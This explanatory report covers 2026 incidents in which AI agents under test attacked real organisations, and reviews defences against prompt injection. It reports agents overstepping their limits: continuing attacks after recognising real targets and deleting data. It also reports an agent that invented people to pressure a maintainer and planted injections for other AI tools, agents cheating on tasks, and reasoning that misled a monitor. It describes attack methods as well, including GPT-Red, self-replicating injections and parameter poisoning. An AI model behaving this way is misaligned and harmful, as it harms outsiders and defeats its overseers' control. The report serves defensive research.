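OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, the earliest in April. An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January.

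| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Reasoned that it was in a simulation and continued |
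| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has studied this case in less depth |

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of this when it happened. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach hadn't noticed either.

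In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers and users intend). The models had been told that everything around them was simulated, and Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to believe this. By 10 September Anthropic had withdrawn that judgement. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It also admits that it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

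The evidence for the new explanation comes mainly from rerunning the models from partway through the incidents. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. When fresh copies of Mythos 5 were shown individual results without the preceding history, they were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Opus 4.7 instead assumed that the real company was a permitted target, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

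The reruns also weakened one reason Anthropic gave for "cautious optimism" in the July account, that its most recent model had stopped by itself. In most of the reruns, that model kept attacking.

Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and had announced their return by 1 September (Kobie, 2026, *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*). New monitors halt a run if the model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and outside partners must meet set requirements before they test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Anthropic has also expanded training that gives the model impossible tasks and rewards it for stopping. The company now says it was a mistake to leave early versions of that training out of Mythos 5. It did so partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy, and staff found the version without them much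 more usable.

In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so it is hard to say how often they would do so on real systems.

### The British test and the Australian portal

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had its own incident the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge on seven models. AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

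In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. The agent, which nobody had attacked, also attempted prompt injection by leaving instructions where it expected other people's AI tools to pick them up. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, though it admits that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on people being vigilant.

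AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and shut everything down within an hour. The activity had begun three days earlier, and nobody had been monitoring the runs live. AISI attributes the behaviour to the agents' persistence, the difficulty of the task, and prompts that sometimes wrongly implied there was no permitted solution. It doesn't consider this a full explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had also never told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and until then it had not been clear that a model with alignment training needed that instruction.

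In June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). OpenAI can list only the cases it has noticed, so 19 is a minimum and does not show how often its agents misbehave.

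### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Measuring how often agents cause harm requires running many of them through the same tasks. The security company Gray Swan does this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that it launched on 1 December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. So far, 20 models have been scored.

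| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash are as given in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

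Gray Swan's broad definition of cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a cache that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. This is tool misuse, even if many people would call it carelessness.

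The cheating scenarios test whether an agent takes a bad shortcut on its own task. The cheating rate does not measure resistance to prompt injection, which Gray Swan tests in a separate benchmark. For example, the email assistant could refuse every bad shortcut and still forward the supplier contract to the stranger.

There is some evidence that small-scale cheating is related to more serious misconduct, a claim quoted in the headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and tested eight of its ordinary models in it. None attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to be more willing to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This supports a link between learning to cheat and attacking, at least for that one model.

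A low score on everyday tasks is still weak evidence about harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber filters off, took unsanctioned actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models in simulated cybersecurity tests. Gray Swan's 0.8% is for GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model may behave better, but the tasks in the two tests were also very different.

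### Security faults, alignment faults or both

Some security specialists treat these incidents mainly as failures of containment. Sophos, a security company, argues that authorising an agent to attack one target does not limit where it goes, so testers should assume it can reach the whole internet until they show otherwise. Kok Tin Gan, head of the security company NyxLab, told PBS that the task is increasingly to govern what authority agents have and which actions need approval. Anthropic's own finding supports this view, since the company believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

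The developers now attribute more of the harm to the models themselves. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the Hugging Face breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and Anthropic moved towards a similar view between July and September. The AISI case is the hardest to explain as a security fault, because the agents had permission to use the internet and never broke out of their sandbox. The Opus 4.7 case is also hard to explain that way, because the model attacked a company it had recognised as real.

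Both sides are partly right. Weak containment let OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents reach outsiders, and the models' behaviour explains what the agents did next. Containment is easier to check, so it makes sense to fix it first. But an agent that handles mail or browses the web can't do its job without access to the outside world, so much more depends on how its model behaves.

Clearer instructions would help but would not be enough. Anthropic thought it likely that Claude would have stayed off the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, told 22 models not to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. The strictest wording, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under it, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from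 searching the web to probing the systems that ran the test.

Defences against prompt injection would have helped in some of these cases more than others. A filter that screens incoming text for planted instructions would not have helped with Opus 4.7, because nobody had planted any. Training a model to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources might have stopped the agent that obeyed "GO", and OpenAI is now adding such training. Least privilege, giving an agent only the access it needs for its task, would have helped more. OpenAI's agents shared one login to the package service, which let them leave notes for one another without exploiting any flaw.

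Checks on an agent's actions would also have helped, whatever caused them. Anthropic replayed its first three incidents and found that the filters that stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks would have blocked all three. Testers leave those filters off because the filters would also block the exercise. A second safeguard, which reviews each action in Claude Code before it runs, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have denied only 7% of the internal research model's actions, perhaps because that run looked so much like a normal exercise.

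OpenAI reports that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic's results are a reason for caution about such monitoring. One of its monitors, which read Mythos 5's reasoning along with its actions, flagged only about 1% of the actions because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the prompts, tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

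## The case for training models to resist injected instructions

An OpenAI agent paused before attacking Hugging Face, then went ahead because another agent had posted "GO". It misjudged who could give it permission. An email assistant makes the same mistake if it forwards a supplier contract because a stranger's message says the manager has approved it. The argument for training is that only the model can make this judgement, so developers have to teach it to judge well.

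An email assistant that ignored every instruction in the messages it read would be safe from a stranger's injected instructions, but of little use to a manager who wants it to deal with suppliers' requests. A coding agent likewise has to follow the installation steps in a library's documentation. Ordinary software can restrict where mail goes or how much an agent spends, but it can't tell whether the manager would want to grant a particular request. That depends on what the request means, who sent it and what she asked the assistant to do. The model can take these into account because it reads both the messages and her instructions.

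Training also protects everyone who uses the model, including people who connect their own tools through MCP. Companies similarly teach accounts clerks to spot fraudulent invoices, since clerks can't do their job without opening invoices. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) sets the goal that users can trust the company's browser agent like "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". OpenAI combines training with monitoring and requests for confirmation.

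### Teaching a model whose instructions count

An instruction hierarchy is a ranking of roles, from the system down to tool output, that a model has to learn from examples. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), OpenAI researchers described how to generate these examples automatically, using two kinds of exercise.

In the first kind of training example, the instructions agreed. The researchers split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts and gave the parts different ranks. The correct answer was still the 20-line Spanish poem, so the model learned to follow low-ranking instructions that fitted the higher ones. In the second kind, a low-ranking instruction contradicted a higher one, and the correct answer was whatever the model would have written if it had never seen the low-ranking instruction. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples, it became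 much more resistant to attacks, even some types they had left out of the training, but it also refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks.

The researchers assumed that every instruction in tool output was illegitimate. This assumption makes training examples easy to produce, but a model that learned the rule perfectly would also ignore a genuine supplier's request for a copy of the contract.

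In adversarial training, the developer takes an ordinary task, plants an injection in something the agent will read, and trains the model to finish the task anyway. In supervised training, the model imitates a correct answer it is given. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answer and receives a reward if it resisted the injection. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, point out that a model trained on a fixed collection of attacks learns the patterns in that collection and remains vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

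SecAlign, a method from researchers at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, uses preference training, in which the model sees a good and a bad answer to the same input. The researchers start with an ordinary instruction and the data it applies to, and insert a second, unrelated instruction into the data. The good answer responds to the original instruction and the bad answer responds to the inserted one. Software can produce such pairs in bulk, with no need for people to label them. Training then reduces this quantity:

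loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(good | x) / π₀(good | x) ) − log( π(bad | x) / π₀(bad | x) ) ] )

Here x is the input containing the injection, π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely, or the bad answer less likely, than under the original model. For the email assistant, the good answer would be the summary and the bad answer a call to search for the contract. Supervised training on the same example would make the summary more likely but would not directly penalise the search.

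The SecAlign researchers reported attack success rates below 10% for a range of injections, including some more sophisticated than those in the training data. In 2025 Meta released Llama models trained with a version of the method, which anyone can download and attack with full knowledge of the defence. Like the early work on the instruction hierarchy, SecAlign is limited by training pairs in which the right response to an instruction in the data is always to ignore it.

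### Marking and screening outside text

Developers can also help a model without retraining it. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Microsoft researchers changed how untrusted text looks, so that the model could keep track of where it came from. They tried three versions:

- **Delimiting** puts markers before and after the text, and the developer's instructions tell the model not to obey anything between them. An attacker who guesses the markers can write a false ending.
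- **Datamarking** puts a special character between the words throughout, so the stranger's paragraph might read "please^forward^the^contract".
- **Encoding** converts the whole text into a code such as Base64, which the model has to decode as it reads. Weaker models make mistakes when they do this.

In the researchers' tests on GPT models, spotlighting cut the attacks' success rate from over 50% to under 2%, with little effect on the agents' ordinary work. Ye and colleagues later found, in their work on roles, that the style of a passage can outweigh the markers around it. That is consistent with datamarking's advantage over delimiting, since datamarking changes the passage itself by putting a mark between every two words. But the model can still read the stranger's claim that the manager approved the request, and may still believe it. The tests also used attacks that weren't written with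 spotlighting in mind.

A detector is a separate model or program that screens what an agent reads or does. An input detector, such as Meta's Prompt Guard, scores how closely each incoming text resembles an injection. If the score passes a threshold, software blocks the text or warns the user. An action detector checks whether a tool call the agent proposes serves the user's request. The Claude Code reviewer that Anthropic tested on its replayed incidents is an action detector.

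The attack in the stranger's email is easier for the action detector to catch. The manager asked for a summary and the agent is about to send a contract to an outside address, so the detector doesn't need to recognise suspicious wording. This advantage shrinks when the manager's instruction is broader. If she has told the agent to deal with suppliers' requests, she may want it to send a contract to an outside address.

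Detectors also raise false alarms, and these add up quickly because most text is harmless. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 emails contain an injection, and a detector catches 95% of injections but wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. Out of 10,000 emails, it will flag about 110, of which around 100 are harmless. If nine in ten warnings are mistaken, users will probably stop reading them. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more injections through.

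### An attacker that improves with practice

If training on a fixed set of attacks teaches a model only those attacks, the developer needs a steady supply of new ones. OpenAI gets many of them from models that it trains as attackers. An early version appeared in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where the attacker earned rewards for succeeding and for writing attacks that differed from its previous ones. By December 2025 OpenAI was using a stronger attacker to harden the agent in its Atlas browser:

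1. The attacker has a harmful goal, such as making the agent send an email or a bank transfer, and drafts an injection.
2. It sends the draft to a simulator, which works out how the browser agent would behave on meeting the injection. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's actions and reasoning.
3. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before it submits a final version.
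4. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to successful attacks, so the attacker improves over many rounds.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the browser agent against the best attacks, giving priority to those that currently work. It also uses the records to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context.

One of the resulting attacks was an email telling the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, resigned on the user's behalf and never wrote the reply. OpenAI says the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports. By the time OpenAI published this account, it had given all Atlas users a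 browser agent trained against the new attacks.

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, applies the idea on a much larger scale. It trained against a varied group of defender models that were learning at the same time. In each round, GPT-Red could change a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, such as one search result or a downloaded market report. It could query the defender a limited number of times before submitting the attack. It got no reward if automatic checks found that it had altered something a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender earned its reward for resisting the attack and completing the original task, so it couldn't do well by refusing everything.

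OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-Red and human red teamers attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios outside GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. Some of the difference comes from practice against the target. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, which was not specially trained as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it had to produce one attack without practice, and did better when it could query the defender first.

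GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

Training on these attacks has made later models harder to fool. An early version of GPT-Red learned to write text resembling the target's own reasoning, which exploits the weakness that Ye and colleagues measured. Such attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained with GPT-Red's help. This is good evidence that training can greatly reduce a known weakness, but weaker evidence that it protects against attacks GPT-Red has not found. For example, GPT-Red's rules usually don't let it control both an email and the website the email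 links to, as an outsider might.

Researchers are still finding new problems. In September OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had produced injections that copied themselves. Simulated agents passed them on in their own emails and files, much as Greshake and colleagues had predicted in 2023. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulations and plans to train future models against this behaviour.

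### What the developers' figures measure

Developers publish many of their injection results in system cards, which report how they tested a new model. OpenAI's lowest failure rates are for direct injection. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of all GPT-Red's direct injection attempts in settings held back from training. But the model had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so a different attacker might do better.

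OpenAI's models fail much more often when the injection is indirect, as it would be for most agents. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT company ctsd, reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections in September but failed in 8.5% of the scenarios with indirect ones. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) gives GPT-6 Sol the same 99.99% resistance to direct injections in October and a failure rate of 2.87% for indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described a similar gap in the previous generation. A likely reason is that a direct attack has to contradict a clear rule from the developer, while an instruction in a document can look like part of the task.

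The threefold difference between Sol and Astra, two models of one generation, could easily come from the choice of scenarios or the number of attempts, so it doesn't establish that Sol is three times as secure. The same caution applies to ctsd's comparison with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, for which it gives a failure rate of 4.8%. OpenAI replaced both GPT-6 models with GPT-6.2 versions in November.

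Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, shows how much the conditions matter. VentureBeat reports these results for one model:

| Setting | Attempts | Added safeguards | Attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
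| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | On | 57.1% |

The last row shows that a persistent attacker still succeeded more than half the time with the safeguards on. A company that read only the first row could reasonably think the problem was solved.

Anthropic's later cards suggest progress. Digital Applied (2026) reports that in coding tests with adaptive attacks and 200 attempts per scenario, the attack success rate was 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for Claude Fable 5, which was released in June. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan. In July, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

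Opus 4.8 was hijacked more often in the coding tests than the older Opus 4.6, which had scored 0%, probably because the attacks had improved or the setting was less restricted rather than because the model was easier to hijack. This makes it hard to follow a trend from card to card, so it is safer to compare models that faced the same test.

The unit of measurement matters too. If 0.41% is the share of single attempts that succeed, and attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded, the defence is very strong.

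### What resistance costs

A model can become harder to hijack by losing general ability or refusing more tasks. OpenAI says its tests of GPT-5.6 showed no loss of general ability and no rise in refusals on tasks it had designed to provoke them. The way GPT-Red's defenders are rewarded makes this plausible, but OpenAI chose the tasks and had an interest in the result.

Some legitimate instructions are very hard to tell from fraudulent ones, however good the training. For example, an email may say that a supplier has changed banks and that future payments should go to a new account. Real suppliers send such emails, but this is also a common fraud. The real and fake emails can be identical, so a model will sometimes pay a thief if it always complies and leave a supplier unpaid if it always refuses. A careful clerk would phone the supplier. An agent could learn to ask a manager before it acts,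 but each question uses up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

The failure rate also stays above zero, and even a very low rate can matter because copies of one model read so much mail. If an injection works once in a thousand tries, an attacker who sends it to 10,000 assistants can expect to hijack ten. If the assistants share the same weaknesses, the outcome is less predictable. Most injections would fail on all of them, but the attacker can keep testing new wording on a private copy of the product and send out only what works.

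None of the three largest American developers has promised a complete solution to prompt injection. OpenAI calls resistance to it "a hard, open problem", and Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved" even after training with GPT-Red. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that a 1% attack success rate against its browser agent was still a meaningful risk. Google DeepMind said in May 2025 that no model is completely immune, and that it aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive.

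Making attacks harder is worthwhile, since most of the planted instructions that Google found on the web were crude. It gives less protection to a company that a capable attacker has singled out. OpenAI itself advises Atlas users to give the agent narrow tasks, check its requests for confirmation, and keep it logged out of their accounts when a task doesn't need them. Logging out helps even when the model follows an injected instruction, because the agent then can't act through those accounts.

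## The case for limiting what a hijacked agent can do

The argument for limiting agents is that some injections will succeed, so ordinary software should ensure that a hijacked agent can't do serious harm. Logging out of accounts keeps a hijacked agent from using them, and the same reasoning applies to everything else an agent can reach.

Limits on what an agent can do matter most against an attacker who can keep trying. Training lowers the chance that any one injection works, but a persistent attacker can still get through, as the results for Claude Opus 4.6 showed. If an agent has no means of sending a file to a stranger, repeated attempts won't make it send one. A company can also inspect and test such a limit before it deploys the agent, which is much harder to do with a model's tendency to refuse. Few people on either side would give up training or limits, but they disagree about which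 to rely on more when a mistake could do serious harm.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

An ordinary agent chooses each action after reading everything so far, including any text an attacker wrote. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, sets out the possible actions before the agent reads anything from outside. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

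1. A planning model reads only the user's request and trusted information such as the tool descriptions. It writes a program, in a restricted form of Python, that specifies which tools to call, in what order and under what conditions.
2. A second model, the quarantined model, reads emails, web pages and documents. It has no tools. The program calls it like a function, for example to extract an address from a message, and it returns a value.
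3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It labels every value with where the value came from and who may read it, and it tracks which values went into making others.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

The split between the two models follows a design that Willison proposed in 2023. That design protects the choice of actions, but an attacker can still corrupt the data those actions use, so CaMeL adds the labels and policies.

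Suppose the office manager's email assistant runs on CaMeL, and she asks for a summary of the morning's messages that need a reply. The planning model writes a program that fetches the messages, passes each one to the quarantined model and displays the results. The program doesn't search files or send mail. The stranger's paragraph may well lead the quarantined model to treat forwarding the contract as approved by the manager, but that model can't forward anything, so it can only return a bad summary.

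The labels matter more if the manager asks the assistant to send Maria the supplier contract, using the address in her latest email. The program might then be:

```
message  = latest_email(sender="Maria")
address  = ask_quarantined_model("Which address does she give?", message)
contract = search_files("supplier contract")
send_email(to=address, attachment=contract)
```

The program already sends the contract, so an attacker no longer needs to add an action. A forged message from Maria could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. But the interpreter has labelled that address as coming from an email, and the contract as readable only by certain people. A policy can block the contract from being sent to anyone else, however persuasive the forged message is. The same policy would also delay the contract if the real Maria had changed her address.

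CaMeL's protection depends on the request being trustworthy. If the manager pasted the stranger's message into her own instructions, the planning model would read it. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, criticise this assumption and propose screening the request as well. They also point out that CaMeL leaves out side channels, which leak information indirectly, for example through the timing of an agent's visible actions.

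### Simpler limits

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a design rule that requires no special interpreter. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run without supervision by a person or some other reliable check. The rule draws on Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property is broader because it covers deleting a file as well as sending one.

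Meta's example is an email assistant, which a developer could restrict in three ways. It could read mail only from trusted senders, work without private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The first would stop the office manager's assistant from reading enquiries from new suppliers, and an attacker might still take over a trusted sender's account. The second would stop it from summarising her inbox. The third would interfere least with her work. Meta also lets an agent change its configuration partway through a session. For example, it could browse the internet, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

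*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies least privilege to individual tool calls. Before the agent reads any outside text, a language model turns the user's request into rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. For the manager's summary, the rules might allow the agent to read the morning's mail and nothing else. Software then checks every call and blocks any that the rules don't allow.

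Some tasks need more permissions once they are under way. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The list, which the agent can't see until it opens the email, requires it to read other recent messages and post a summary on Slack. A model proposes new permission rules, and a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether they would permit anything the old rules did not. Rules that only narrow the agent's permissions take effect at once, and any others need approval. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. Even if the injection leads the model to propose a rule that allows this, the solver will identify the new permission to send email as an expansion, which needs approval.

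A sandbox limits the files, programs and network connections that an agent can reach. Sophos describes nono, a tool that uses the operating system's kernel to enforce a list of permitted resources and keeps credentials out of the agent's memory. OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, can run each session's tool calls in a separate container, but users have to switch this on, and the documentation warns that it is "not a perfect security boundary". Sandboxes suit coding agents, which could otherwise read stored passwords or damage unrelated projects. They protect an email assistant much less, because its mail tool has to reach the outside world.

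The table shows how each measure would affect the theft of the supplier contract when the manager has asked only for a summary.

| Measure | Effect on the theft | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's separate planner | The stranger's message can't add a file search or an outgoing email | Corrupt the summary |
| CaMeL's labels and policies | Not needed here, but would stop the contract going to an unauthorised reader if the task involved sending it | Anything the policies allow |
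| Rule of Two | Blocks mail to unknown recipients, or requires a check first | Mislead the person who checks |
| Progent | Blocks the file search and the outgoing email, because no rule allows them | Corrupt the summary, or seek wider permissions |
| Sandbox | Little, if the assistant reaches mail and company files through approved tools | Misuse those tools |
| Least privilege | The assistant has no access to the company's files for this task | Misuse the mail it can read |
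| Human approval | The manager sees the outside address before the email goes | Rely on her not looking closely |

### What the protection costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent assigns work to several specialist agents. The tests used five models and no policies, so they measured only the effect of separating planning from reading. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points overall and 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

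Part of the loss arises because CaMeL's planner has to write the program without seeing any tool output. An ordinary agent can work out the format of a tool's output from the output itself, but CaMeL's planner needs the format in advance, so the researchers had to add it to every tool's description. The smaller loss for strong models supports the defenders' expectation that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning. Better models may also need CaMeL less. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without it, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, might have succeeded.

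Planning blind is harder still when an agent operates a computer through its screen, since the plan has to work whether or not a browser is open and wherever a button appears. In Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues' *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planner writes a program with branches for foreseeable situations. A quarantined model looks at the screen and answers questions such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the interpreter takes the matching branch. The average program made 41 tool calls and had 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks.

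This system, CaMeL-NOVA, kept up to 57% of the performance of a frontier model without it. That figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and counts a task as complete if any of five attempts succeeded. When only the first attempt counted, the figure was 28%. A small open model, UI-TARS, appeared to gain from the system, completing 29.0% of tasks compared with 24.4% on its own. That result is for three attempts, and the same calculation for first attempts gives about 22%. Foerster and colleagues found that results depended mainly on the planning model, so the small model also had help from a stronger one.

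Some runtime guards restrict the agent less because they let it plan as it goes. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such guard. Whenever a tool returns something, the guard saves the agent's state and reruns the model several times without carrying out any action. In some of these runs, it first strips the instructions out of the tool's output. If the agent's proposed action depends on those instructions, the guard removes them and lets the agent continue with the user's task.

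No attack succeeded against AgentSentry in tests on AgentDojo with three models. Agents completed an average of 76.10% of their tasks while under attack, and the false-positive rate on harmless tasks was between 2.06% and 5.15%. AgentSentry seems to reduce task completion much less than CaMeL does, although the tests were different. But AgentSentry depends on how a model behaves in the reruns, so its perfect score shows only that it stopped the attacks Zhang and colleagues tried. By contrast, CaMeL's planner never reads the injection, so no wording can change the program the planner writes.

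### The right tool with the wrong details

An attacker can leave an agent's action alone and change one of its details. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, call this parameter poisoning. For example, a user asks an agent to pay someone whose account number is in a protected record. The attacker puts a different number in other text the agent reads, and the agent sends the money there. The log shows a payment the user did ask for, so a defence that looks for unexpected actions doesn't detect the attack.

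Wang and colleagues built 144 pairs of tasks, each with a clean version and an attacked one. An undefended agent running Qwen3.6-27B used the attacker's value in 93.06% of the attacked tasks. Spotlighting, which marks outside text to help the model recognise it, reduced this only to 69.44%. CaMeL, with its policies on, reduced it to 0.69%, or one task in 144, but it also cut the share of clean tasks the agent completed from 90.28% to 43.75%. With GPT-4o, clean-task completion fell similarly, from 81.94% to 39.58%.

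CaMeL can therefore stop parameter poisoning, but in this test it also cut the agent's useful work by about half. Wang and colleagues tested it only with policies on, so their figures don't show how much of the loss came from the policies and how much from planning without seeing the tools' output. Neither model was among the strongest available, and Peters-Gill and colleagues' results suggest that a better planner would lose less.

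Different tests also favour different sides. Ilia Shumailov, who helped design CaMeL, co-wrote both *Can CaMeLs Talk?* and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Wang and colleagues did not work on CaMeL, but they were proposing a rival to it.

A rival system, AuthorityFlow, addresses a weakness in judging a value only by its source. An email may be a good source for the time of a meeting but a bad one for a bank account number. For each task, AuthorityFlow uses a model to decide which sources may settle which facts, and fixes those decisions before it checks any value the agent proposes. It then traces each value back to its source. Attacks succeeded in 13 of the 144 tasks (9.03%), and the agent completed 82.64% of clean tasks. A company that pays invoices would probably still prefer CaMeL, because one successful attack could cost more than many unfinished tasks. AuthorityFlow's balance between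 blocking attacks and completing tasks looks better for planning a trip.

### Harm within permitted bounds

An attacker can also exploit the branches in CaMeL-NOVA's programs. Most of its programs for web tasks include a step that dismisses cookie banners. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement, and the quarantined model directed the agent to click on it, which took the agent to the attacker's site. The researchers call this branch steering, because the agent is still following its program. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and using a second model as a check, but some attacks got past each defense.

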